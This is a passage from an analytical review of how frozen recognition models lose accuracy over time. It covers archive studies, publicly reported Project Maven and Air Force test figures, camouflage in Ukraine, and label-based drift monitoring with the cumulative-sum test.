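| YOLOv5 | one day | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| YOLOv5 | one week | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| YOLOv5 | one month | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Faster R-CNN | one day | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Faster R-CNN | one week | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Faster R-CNN | one month | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Between January and April, the detectors lost between a third and three-fifths of their average precision. Nikolov and colleagues conclude that more varied training footage made all their models better and more stable. Their results support this for most of the image-reconstruction networks but not for the detectors, which did slightly better in every test month when trained on a single day than when trained on all of February. With so few frames, these small differences may be noise.

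The detector's score fell by more than a third on the August footage because of the change in season rather than the model's age. The camera recorded from May to September 2020 and again from January to May 2021, so the February training footage is from 2021 and the August test footage is from 2020, six months earlier. Of the three test months, only April came after the training month.

Temperature accounted for little of the variation in detection scores, although a person who stands out as bright against cold ground may look dark against warm ground. The detectors did about equally badly on the April footage, which averaged 4.5°C, and the August footage, which averaged 16.9°C. Across individual images, the correlation between temperature and detection score was 0.26 for YOLOv5 and 0.35 for Faster R-CNN, which corresponds to about 7% and 13% of the variation. The correlation with humidity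 was no stronger for YOLOv5 and somewhat stronger for Faster R-CNN (0.46). Nikolov and colleagues also tested whether past weather helps to predict later scores, and for the detectors the result depended on the version of the test. They describe a strong causal relationship, but that description fits the detectors less well than the image-reconstruction networks, whose error had a correlation with temperature of up to 0.68.

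*ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that used an extended version of the archive. Teams trained models on February footage and had to find people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in footage from eight other months. The scoring required more accurate box positions, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

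| Detector | Jan | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Runner-up | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| YOLOv5 baseline | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Better detectors scored higher throughout the year but still did worse in summer. The winner's score fell by 38% from January to July, and the baseline's fell by 53%. Both leading teams then did better in September than in January, which is odd because September in Denmark is far warmer than February. The mix of objects may partly explain this, since the score averages over four classes, two of them rare. The recovery also depended on the training footage. When the runner-up trained on a single day's footage, its September score was 0.14, the lowest of its eight months.

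Neither study trained a detector on July footage and tested it on other July footage, so it is unknown how much of the dip comes from harder summer scenes. Nikolov and colleagues came closest when they added a week of March footage to the training set. YOLOv5's score rose from 0.49 to 0.66 in April and from 0.48 to 0.61 in August. It also rose from 0.79 to 0.87 in January, when the weather already matched the old training set, so some of the gain probably came from having twice as many frames.

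### Two years at Texas watering holes

Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues (2020), in *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection*, used neural networks to decide whether images from motion-triggered cameras at artificial watering holes in Texas contained an animal. They trained one network on daytime images and another on night images, all from July 2017, then tested both on randomly chosen images from 2019.

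By day, the probability of detection fell by 5 points to 81%, while the false-alarm rate rose by almost 20 points to 22%. The starting figures come from the paper's main benchmark, not from a separate test of the 2017 networks. The rise in false alarms matters more than the missed detections because only about one image in 15 in the volunteer-labelled part of the archive contains an animal. At that base rate, precision would drop from about 71% to 21%. At night, the probability of detection fell by 4 points to 95% and the false-alarm rate stayed at about 4%.

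The difference between day and night suggests that the daytime network failed for much the same reason as the radar classifiers that learned the ground around a vehicle. Both networks were two years old and were used at the same kind of site. But the infrared flash washes out most of the background at night, whereas daytime images show vegetation that has grown, rocks that have moved and, in some cases, a fountain in a new place. Season can't be the whole explanation, because on images from one day in July 2019, the same calendar month as the training images, the daytime network found 67% of the animals and raised false alarms on 40% of the empty images.

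Moallem and colleagues then retrained the network with a sample of images from that July day and reported perfect scores. But they tested it on images from the same day, so the result can't serve as the recent-model comparison. The network may have scored perfectly only because it had memorised the scene.

Accuracy can also fall over a shorter interval. *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes a cattle posture classifier that lost accuracy between recordings from 2024 and 2025, partly because it had relied on signals specific to the setting. Two years of data give only one interval, which isn't enough to establish a rate of decline.

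### Satellite images and old portraits

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is the best public source for comparing an unchanged model with a recent one. It contains six tasks drawn from five dated archives. In the task closest to target recognition, a network assigns a satellite image to one of 62 types of land use. The network is trained on images from 2002 to 2015 and tested on images from 2016 and 2017.

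For each task they also trained a model on data from all periods, including the later one, and scored it on the same later data. The last column below is the difference between the two models' scores. All figures are accuracy except those for death in hospital, which are the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

| Task | Frozen model, training period | Frozen model, later period | All-period model, later period | Loss due to age |
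|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% | 3.7 points |
| Gender in yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% | 15.1 points |
| Death in hospital | 90.9% | 72.9% | 91.0% | 18.1 points |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% | none |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% | 7.7 points |
| Field of a scientific preprint | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% | 6.2 points |

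For satellite images, nearly all of the four-point loss is due to the model's age. Results were worse than average in a bad year, when the frozen model scored 46% and the all-period model 52%. If both scores come from the same year, about half of the frozen model's 12-point fall came from images that were harder for both models. The all-period model also trained on data from the test years, which no operator could do in practice, so the last column is a generous estimate of what an update could recover.

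Yao and colleagues write that the comparison rules out harder test data as the cause of the losses in all six tasks, but their figures for hospital readmission contradict this. The model trained on the later years did worse on them than the frozen model, so the loss on this task is a sign of a harder period or noise rather than of ageing (the frozen model's score varied by about 3.5 points between training runs).

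The paper's headline figure is an average drop of 20%. For ordinary training, its table gives a drop of 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores. More importantly, the paper included only archives with a substantial drop between the training and test periods, so the collection can be used to study what ageing looks like where it occurs, but not to estimate how often it occurs.

*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) tries to measure how quickly accuracy declines on the same kind of satellite data. It trains models on data up to successive years and tests each on all later years. A model's stability horizon is the time until its accuracy falls below a set limit. For one common training method, the horizon averaged 5.1 years, and marked drift appeared after about six. A stricter limit would give a shorter horizon, and the 16-year archive has few starting years followed by a long run of later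 images. Still, this decline is much slower than that of a detector that fails between winter and spring, though land use also changes more slowly than the heat pattern of a harbour, which changes daily.

The yearbook portraits are very different from target recognition data, but they cover more than 80 years. Yao and colleagues trained on portraits from before 1970 and found that accuracy fluctuated instead of falling steadily, and was higher for 1991–1996 than for 1981–1986. *Drift Happens* (2026) compares many network designs on the same portraits and finds that those most accurate at first lose accuracy fastest. It attributes this to their heavier use of details specific to the training period, such as hairstyles. On the most distant years, all the designs perform about equally, little better than guessing. These results suggest that a buyer who picks the recogniser with the best acceptance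 score could be picking the one that will lose accuracy fastest, though a single archive of small grey portraits is weak evidence for a general rule.

### What counts as degradation

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports degradation in 91% of cases, each of which pairs one of 32 datasets with one of four standard types of model. The models predict the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, delays at four hospital facilities, departure delays at 15 American airports, and the next day's closing price of 11 stocks. All of them predict a number, and none works with images.

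In each simulated deployment, a model trained on one year of data up to a random date and then faced data from a random number of days later. The measure is a ratio,

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at training.

A ratio of 1 means no change. A ratio of 2 means that the typical error has grown by only about 41%, because the errors are squared. Since the dates are random, a difficult spring serves as training data in some runs and as test data in others, so differences in difficulty tend to cancel. Long-term trends do not cancel, however. If a share price doubles, for example, errors in dollars will tend to grow even for a newly trained model.

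Vela and colleagues do not say how large a rise in error counts as degradation. Elsewhere they treat a model as accurate as long as its ratio stays below 2, but they don't connect this limit with the 91%. The 91% could therefore include both pairings whose error rose by a few per cent over several years and pairings whose error rose sharply.

A useful definition of drift has to start with the loss that the user can tolerate. A statistical test isn't enough, because its result also depends on the number of records. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues say that drift has occurred when a model's error rate differs significantly between one period and the next. One of their archives has about seven million disk records. With half a million records in each period, a rise in the error rate from 1.00% to 1.05% would be significant, although few operators would care. With the 100 frames per month in the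 harbour study, a serious loss could fail to reach significance.

Vela and colleagues describe several patterns of decline, which are more informative than their percentage. Some errors grew steadily, while others stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. On the Basel weather data, a neural network worked well for a year and then failed, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In another group, the median error barely changed but the gap between good and bad runs widened, so a user watching a typical result would have noticed nothing. Extending a straight line from the first few months would have predicted neither the failures nor the widening gap.

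### Hospital records

Medicine has some of the longest records of any safety-critical field, partly because hospitals routinely record whether patients recover, which provides the labels. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) summarises several multi-year studies. One used 1.83 million Maryland discharge records from 2016 to 2018 to follow four models that predicted, at emergency admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. The models remained effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. Cross-validation, in which developers test a model on held-back records from the training period, was a poor predictor of how long the models would remain effective. Another study followed five models of risk in British heart surgery from 2012 to 2019 and found strong evidence that their performance declined.

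A nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury found that they kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the true rates. Guan and colleagues attribute this drift to changes in how common the injury was and in how the measurements related to it. A model that doubled every patient's true risk would still rank them perfectly. A target recogniser with the same fault would rank its reports correctly, but a fixed confidence threshold would let through the wrong number of them, and a tester who checked only the ranking would miss the fault.

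The hospital-death task in the table above has the largest loss due to age, 18 points, but models trained for it aged quite differently. Yao and colleagues trained the model three times with different random starting values. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.6 points on the training period and 9 points on the later period. A buyer could not have used the training-period scores to predict which of the three would age best.

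### Models that held up

Decline with age does not seem to be general, because long archives contain quite a few exceptions. Even if the 91% figure is taken at face value, 11 or 12 pairings did not degrade. In one of them, the error on hospital data stayed nearly flat for years although patient numbers drifted downwards. The false-alarm rate of the night-time trail-camera network also hardly changed in two years.

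*Severe but Harmless* (2026) goes further, though it tests forecasting models rather than image models. It evaluates two large models, without retraining, under nine combinations of dataset and type of change. In seven of the nine, the models' performance held steady or improved. The changes that scored as most severe were moves to off-peak periods, where both models did better, presumably because quiet periods are easier to forecast. Across all the tests, severity and degradation were negatively correlated (−0.51). Some of the changes were between places rather than over time, and the measure compares each model's loss with that of a simple historical average, so a model could lose some accuracy and still count as stable. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a frozen model must get worse as its data change.

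Other declines reverse. Vela and colleagues found errors that rose and fell over 365 days in predictions of flight and hospital delays, even though the raw data showed no visible seasonal pattern. When they trained a network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, the yearly cycle in its errors became stronger and its peaks higher. The harbour detectors, trained on at most one month of footage, are an extreme case of such limited training. For the first six months, a model trained on only part of the year looks exactly like one that is ageing, and researchers can't distinguish the two with an archive shorter than a year.

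Frozen models therefore do not always get worse over time, but they often do, at a rate that depends on what changes around them and on what they learned to rely on. A model's age in months is at best a proxy for the amount of relevant change. These studies cannot be used to estimate how often models decline, because their designs favour decline. Yao and colleagues selected for drops in performance, Nikolov and colleagues trained on the coldest footage they had, and Vela and colleagues kept only models that performed well at the start, which had more room to decline.

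### Classified recognisers

For a military recogniser, age is an even poorer proxy for change in the data. The harbour camera stayed in one place, but a recogniser on an aircraft can encounter new terrain, a new climate and new vehicles within a single flight, then spend a year over familiar ground. A horizon of five years for satellite images, or of one year for a hospital model, is therefore almost useless for predicting when such a recogniser will fail.

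Public archives also lack an opponent who exploits a recogniser's weak spots. Such an opponent could make performance decline faster and more suddenly than it does in the archives, and could concentrate the decline in the targets that matter most.

An armed force could run the same test on its own stored imagery, though outsiders would probably not see the result. The test's main weakness would be its labels. In the harbour study, people marked every person in the selected frames, including those the detector missed, whereas military analysts are more likely to have verified the objects a recogniser reported than those it missed. If missed targets are never labelled, the measured probability of detection will be too high, and it can stay high even as the recogniser misses more targets.

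## Reports from military tests and operations

Almost everything the public knows about the accuracy of military recognisers comes from speeches, interviews and press reports. These sources usually give one rounded number without describing the test that produced it. They can show that large failures happen outside the laboratory, but a reader can seldom tell what a number measures or how well it would apply to another system.

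### An Air Force recogniser on a new sensor

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the recogniser first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile using data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. It then searched for several missiles using data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the recogniser was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data but estimated its own accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data.

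That confidence implied an error rate of one in ten, but the actual rate was three in four. Confidence apparently stayed high here, whereas in the experiment with blurred ship photographs it fell somewhat as the blur increased. A rule that sent low-confidence images to an analyst would therefore probably have missed most of the errors.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which of them caused the drop in performance. Simpson said that the recogniser had done well under the original conditions but gave no score for them, and he did not define accuracy. The definition matters when a scene contains several missiles. If a recogniser finds each of four missiles with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others, it finds 70% of the missiles but finds all four in only 24% of the scenes.

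The system was experimental, and its accuracy fell because the data came from a different sensor, so the result is not evidence that such systems get worse with years in service. Later accounts describe the result less carefully. In a 2026 article about the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Air Force Times still calls the system experimental but writes that it scored 25% "in real conditions", which a reader could easily mistake for its performance in the field.

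Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that this kind of failure arises when the training data include too much from one sensor view and too little from others. Armed forces are prone to it because they may have huge stores of overhead imagery but almost nothing from other angles, and they can't photograph Russian or Chinese missiles as freely as a car company photographs pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones.

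### Project Maven and human analysts

The best-known accuracy figures for a fielded system come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended to satellite images. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, distinguishes Maven's target recognition from the Maven Smart System, though both are often called Maven. The Maven Smart System is a software platform that shows the recognisers' output alongside other intelligence and helps officers choose weapons. It can speed up a headquarters' work even if the recognisers are mediocre.

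In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had used Maven in live-fire exercises. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg story, attributes the figures to tests and describes the task only as identifying objects. Air Force Times adds that accuracy dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, and describes all of these figures as Pentagon data. Neither account gives the number of images, the sensor type or how long analysts had for each image.

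It is also unclear whether 60% is the probability of detection, precision or something else. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a magazine review of a book about Maven, reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At 60% precision, it would also have made fifteen correct detections per square kilometre, which is plausible over a crowded vehicle park but not over open country. The 60% is therefore more likely to be the share of objects that Maven recognised, though the two figures may come from different recognisers.

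At face value, the machine did worse than people, missing or misnaming 40% of objects while people got 16% wrong. The argument for using it starts with the fact that people also make mistakes and work slowly. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. *Point, click, destroy* describes how American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the Maven team later ran the software on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This is a single case chosen afterwards, and the review does not mention how many false alarms the software raised on similar footage.

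Comparing the recogniser's 60% with the analysts' 84% leaves out workload. Suppose that 100 vehicles are spread over 1,000 square kilometres and that analysts have time to search a tenth of the area. If they detect 84% of the vehicles there, they find about 8. A recogniser that covers the whole area and detects 60% finds 60, but at ten incorrect detections per square kilometre it also produces 10,000 false alarms. Whether it helps then depends on how fast people can discard them.

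Katrina Manson, who wrote the Bloomberg story and then the book on Maven, similarly warned in a 2026 interview with The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms because it lacked a baseline for human performance. Team members also argued that comparing the software with humans was unfair, since it could search areas that no human could and pass its finds to a person for checking. The 84% is therefore best taken as one unit's score on one test, not as the general accuracy of human analysts.

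Official statements from 2025 and 2026 do not update these figures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, mostly publishes measures of speed. In May 2025, its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that one unit had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). He told The Cipher Brief that Maven's latency, the delay before results arrive, had improved by 80% in a year. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using the platform matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These measures of speed and staffing would not reveal an increase in the share of wrong targets.

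NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving the models "to meet or exceed human" performance as one of the objectives Maven has helped with. The page does not say whether any model has reached that level, and it gives no accuracy scores. The agency has set up an accreditation scheme with formal criteria for accuracy and reliability. MeriTalk reports that two models have passed, one of them from Maven, but gives no scores for either.

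### From desert to jungle and snow

Manson's reporting is the fullest public account of how Maven's recognisers performed in new places. Their early training video came mostly from drones over the Middle East. *Point, click, destroy* reports a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow dust. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy in the Philippines fell to 30% or lower, and that the objects differed as well as the background.

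The fall in performance is consistent with the radar experiments on new scenes, where Shaya could hide the background to test its effect. Nobody has published such a test for the Philippines, so it is unclear how much the jungle, the new objects and perhaps the light or altitude each contributed.

According to Manson, the recognisers failed to find tanks in Ukraine in 2022 and could not handle snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing strike damage. Snow is covariate shift, but the wrecks are a different problem, because a recogniser trained only on "tank" has no separate class for a destroyed one. Someone had to define that class and label examples of it; more snowy images would not have solved the problem.

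Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans then collected satellite images of the Russian columns on the road to Kyiv and had their contractors retrain the recognisers, and the scores began to recover. Manson does not give the final score or say how long the recovery took, but she stresses that it was slow and that such a delay matters most in the opening days of a war. Retraining a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, which also reports that the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. "Maven's accuracy" therefore refers to the scores of many recognisers, and a change in the figure may partly reflect a change in which ones were running.

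Collecting data in advance does not guarantee accurate recognition. In 2023, the United States began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels and train recognisers on them. Manson reports that officials have since shown the top US military officer a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer. She also reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, and that on a boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking.

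### Camouflage and retraining in Ukraine

In June 2026, photographs showed Russian military trucks painted with vivid stripes. Ukrainian drones were attacking supply vehicles far behind the front at the time. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the patterns would certainly affect a detector that had not been trained on them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly. He predicted that developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, the Russians would change the paint, and the cycle would repeat. RFE/RL had already seen a truck with a different, swirling pattern.

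*Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from Humphreys's own Radionavigation Lab at UT Austin, repeats this explanation without adding measurements. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a striped truck is another case of covariate shift and new training images are the usual remedy. But developers can't collect thousands of images of a new paint scheme until trucks that use it are on the road, and the opponent can make those images obsolete at any time by changing the scheme.

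They could instead train a looser detector that responds to anything shaped like a truck, but De Cubber warns that a detector trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses. Ukrainian drones search for targets on roads that civilian and military vehicles share, so a looser detector might find more striped trucks but also have a higher false-alarm rate on civilian traffic.

A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that "we are continuously adapting too", but he would not discuss specifics. He also said that a human authorises every strike. According to RFE/RL, the American-made Hornet drone lets an operator select an object, which software may have flagged, and then attacks it. Humphreys thinks a person can easily recognise a truck despite the stripes. If so, the paint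 may keep software from drawing an operator's attention to a truck without protecting a truck that the operator has already noticed.

Regular retraining was part of the Ukrainian approach before the stripes appeared. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It finds that recognisers must be continuously updated with real battlefield data to stay accurate as the enemy's evasion tactics change. Ukrainian companies therefore train small models on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. The companies get the data from their own operations, social media and selected parts of the defence ministry's collection.

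Sources disagree about how well target recognition software handles camouflage and decoys. CSIS reports that the software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, whereas Humphreys expects striped trucks to confuse it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Both views could be right, because a thermal camera may reveal a vehicle under netting that a person misses in ordinary video, while paint may mislead a model that relies on colour and texture.

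Claims about recognition range also conflict. CSIS gives an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in the best conditions. In the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a Ukrainian manufacturer says that the cameras on small attack drones can't recognise targets at 500 metres, and calls the technology "raw". The same report describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. One video isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and both armies choose which videos to release.

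CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. This rate measures how often a drone reaches and hits a target, and does not show how well the drone recognises targets. It rises mainly because the drone no longer depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. A drone with no recogniser could reach 80% if an operator had picked the target.

Nobody has published a measured loss of accuracy from the striped paint. The closest official statement is an older, more general one about disguise. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, a measure Russia had adopted by 2023. She gave no figure. Matviyuk's rough figure of "less than half" can't show a decline because he gives no earlier value to compare it with.

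### Who measured, and with what interest

The data behind every figure in the table are closed to outsiders.

| Claim | Who measured or judged | Sample disclosed | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force recogniser 25% right, 90% confident | US Air Force, as described by Simpson | None | Simpson wanted such work to continue |
| Maven 60%, analysts 84% | Tests involving the 18th Airborne Corps, as reported by Bloomberg | None | The Corps was a leading user of Maven |
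| Maven 70% in Afghanistan, 30% in the Philippines | Not stated; reported by Manson | None | Her sources include people who built Maven |
| Fewer than half of camouflaged targets captured | Aero Center's director | None | He sells drones that leave the final decision to an operator |
| Striped paint reduces detection | Nobody; two academics' judgement | Not applicable | No evident stake |
| Faster targeting with Maven | NGA and Army units | One exercise, or none | NGA ran that part of the programme |

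The unfavourable figures deserve somewhat more trust than the favourable ones. Simpson told his audience that the Air Force should go on developing target recognition, so he had little reason to exaggerate a failure, whereas an agency that reports faster targeting has an incentive to pick its best exercise. This reasoning supports only the direction of a result, not its size, so Simpson's "maybe about 25 percent" is still a rough estimate.

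Almost every public figure on Maven's accuracy comes from one well-informed journalist, Manson, and repetition makes these figures look better supported than they are. The 60% and 84% in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* and in Air Force Times both come from her Bloomberg story, and the 30% for the Philippines comes from her later research. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises the neutrality of Manson's book and notes that she conducted hundreds of interviews, but adds that readers might wonder whether she sometimes received a curated view. Air Force Times also cites the Maven figures to support Matviyuk's remark about camouflage, though they describe a different system and different targets.

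### The missing accuracy curve

To plot accuracy over time, an outsider would need scores for one unchanged recogniser on several dates, each based on verified labels. Secrecy keeps outsiders from getting such scores over time. Kraus writes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes how the Army helped to develop the Maven Smart System but withholds details of the system because it is still in operational use. This secrecy has a military reason, since an opponent who knew that accuracy fell every winter could choose to move then.

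Even an armed force with full access might struggle to plot the degradation curve. *Point, click, destroy* recounts that when the Maven team wanted to train a submarine-hunting algorithm, it found that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after each mission. Years of old drone video were stored in cupboards in a form the team couldn't use. Labelling was also a problem, because the first labellers were volunteers from the armed services who worked inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. NGA has since put out a labelling contract worth about $700 million, but it is for training recognisers, and labelled training images do not show which targets a recogniser missed on operations.

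There is one short public series of accuracy figures. Defense One (2017) reported in December on a trial in which Maven's software analysed video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. A few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. Just over a week in, after several updates, it was right about 80% of the time. Because the software changed between these two measurements, they show how fast developers could improve a new system on one video feed, but not how an unchanged recogniser would have performed.

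Kraus's account of Maven's first deployment, in Somalia the same year, is less favourable. Special operations troops at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after it became more helpful, more than half of its detections were wrong. Both reports may be accurate, because a recogniser can correctly identify 80% of the real objects while most of its detections are false alarms. Nobody outside the programme can check this, because no counts have been published from either place.

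Even if an armed force released a model's scores over time, frequent retraining would make them hard to interpret. If Ukrainian developers update a model every few weeks, its monthly scores come from different versions. Steady scores could mean either that little had changed or that the developers had kept up with large changes. To tell which, they would also have to test an old version on the new images, as the archive studies did with their frozen models.

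## Detecting decline when some identifications can be checked

An armed force that can check even a small share of its recogniser's answers can track errors without waiting for an archive to build up. It labels each checked answer right or wrong and feeds the labels to a monitor that gives an alert when errors become too frequent. The statistics behind such monitors go back to the quality control of the 1950s. Getting the labels is harder, because they come late and the checked answers are seldom representative.

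### Where labels come from

Later imagery can settle an identity within hours or days if a sharper sensor passes over the same spot or a vehicle drives out from under the trees. Recovered objects give the most certain labels, because a clearance team can dig up and examine what a mine detector marked, and troops who capture ground can inspect the wrecks on it. But recovery may take weeks or months, and it is possible only on ground that their own side controls. Analyst review is usually the fastest source, though an analyst's verdict is an opinion, often based on the same image that the recogniser used. In the Maven tests that Bloomberg reported, analysts misidentified 16% of objects.

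A 30-day delay in labeling delays any monitor that uses the labels by 30 days. It also distorts the measured error rate if hard cases take longer to label than easy ones. For example, if analysts label clear images the same day but leave unclear ones until a later flight, the most recent error rates will be too low. To avoid this, the monitor should score each day only after nearly all the cases chosen from it have labels.

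### Misses that nobody checks

If analysts check only what the recogniser reports, they can miss a serious decline. Suppose the recogniser from the first section, which examined 100,000 objects, 5,000 of them real targets, drops from a probability of detection of 0.95 to 0.70 while its false-alarm rate stays the same. Missed targets rise from 250 to 1,500, but precision, the only measure analysts can calculate from checked reports, falls only from 83% to 79%. If false alarms fell in the same proportion as detections, as they might in haze, precision wouldn't change.

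A random audit of the unreported objects corrects this. In a sample of 1,000, an analyst would find about 3 missed targets before the decline and about 16 after it. Multiplying the number found by the ratio of unreported objects to audited objects gives an estimate of all the misses. The sample has to be drawn from the original imagery, because pre-screening discards some objects before they reach the classifier.

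Cases chosen at random for checking don't all need the same chance of selection. Suppose a recogniser makes 10,000 identifications. 1,000 have low confidence, and 30% of those are wrong. The other 9,000 have high confidence, and 2% of those are wrong, so the true error rate is 4.8%. Analysts check a random half of the low-confidence group and find 150 errors, then check a random twentieth of the high-confidence group and find 9. The raw error rate among checked cases is 16.7%. Weighting each error by the inverse of its chance of selection gives an estimate of 150 × 2 + 9 × 20 = 480 errors in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

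Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combines this weighting with a division of the cases into groups. The method is meant for models that rarely err and teams that must choose all their checks at once. Under mild conditions, the estimate is unbiased and more precise than with either technique alone, even if the guess about where the errors lie is rough. A very bad guess can cancel the gain. The Air Force recogniser that was 25% right and 90% confident would be such a case, since most of its errors would fall in the group that gets few checks. Weighting also cannot correct for cases that have no chance of being checked, such as a vehicle that nobody will see again.

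### The cumulative-sum test

The classic rule for watching a stream of results is the cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Aue and Kirch (2024), in *The state of cumulative sum sequential changepoint testing 70 years after Page*, describe its setting as quality control, where an inspector wants an alarm as soon as a process leaves its normal range. The test keeps a running score of the evidence that the error rate has risen. Its designer picks two error rates, an acceptable one p₀ and a bad one p₁. Each checked case changes the score by the logarithm of how much more probable the result is at the bad rate than at the acceptable one:

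- after an error, z = ln(p₁ / p₀);
- after a correct answer, z = ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)).

The score W starts at zero, and after each case t the monitor computes

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + z(t)).

It gives an alert when W reaches a threshold. The reset at zero keeps a long run of good results from pushing W far below zero, which would delay an alert if errors later increased.

With an acceptable error rate of 5% and a bad one of 12%, each error adds ln(2.4) = 0.875 to the score and each correct answer subtracts 0.077. It takes 11 or 12 correct answers to cancel one error. At the 5% rate, correct answers outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 12%, it climbs by an average of 0.12 × 0.875 − 0.88 × 0.077 = 0.0377 per checked case.

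*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves that, for tests of this form with a threshold of ln(A), the average number of checked cases before a false alert is at least A, provided that the chance of an error on each case, given the earlier ones, never exceeds 5%. For A = 1,000, the threshold is 6.91. Dividing it by 0.0377 gives a detection delay of about 183 checked cases. The true average is slightly shorter because the score can't start below zero. If analysts check one identification in twenty, 183 checks correspond to about 3,700 identifications.

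The guarantee is very conservative. At a steady error rate of exactly 5%, the average gap between false alerts at this threshold is roughly 50,000 checked cases. A designer who calculates the gap for the particular error rates, for example by simulation, could lower the threshold to a little over 3, keep the gap near 1,000 checked cases and cut the delay to about 70.

Other assumptions may delay detection more than caution does. The score drifts upward only if the true error rate exceeds about 8%, so a rise from 5% to 7% could go unnoticed for a very long time. Imperfect labels also slow the test. If reviewers misjudge 16% of the answers they check, the same rate at which the Maven analysts misidentified objects, then a rise in the true error rate from 5% to 12% raises the observed rate only from 19.4% to 24.2%. Even a test designed for those two observed rates would need about 1,000 checked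 cases instead of 183.

### The Drift Detection Method and ADWIN

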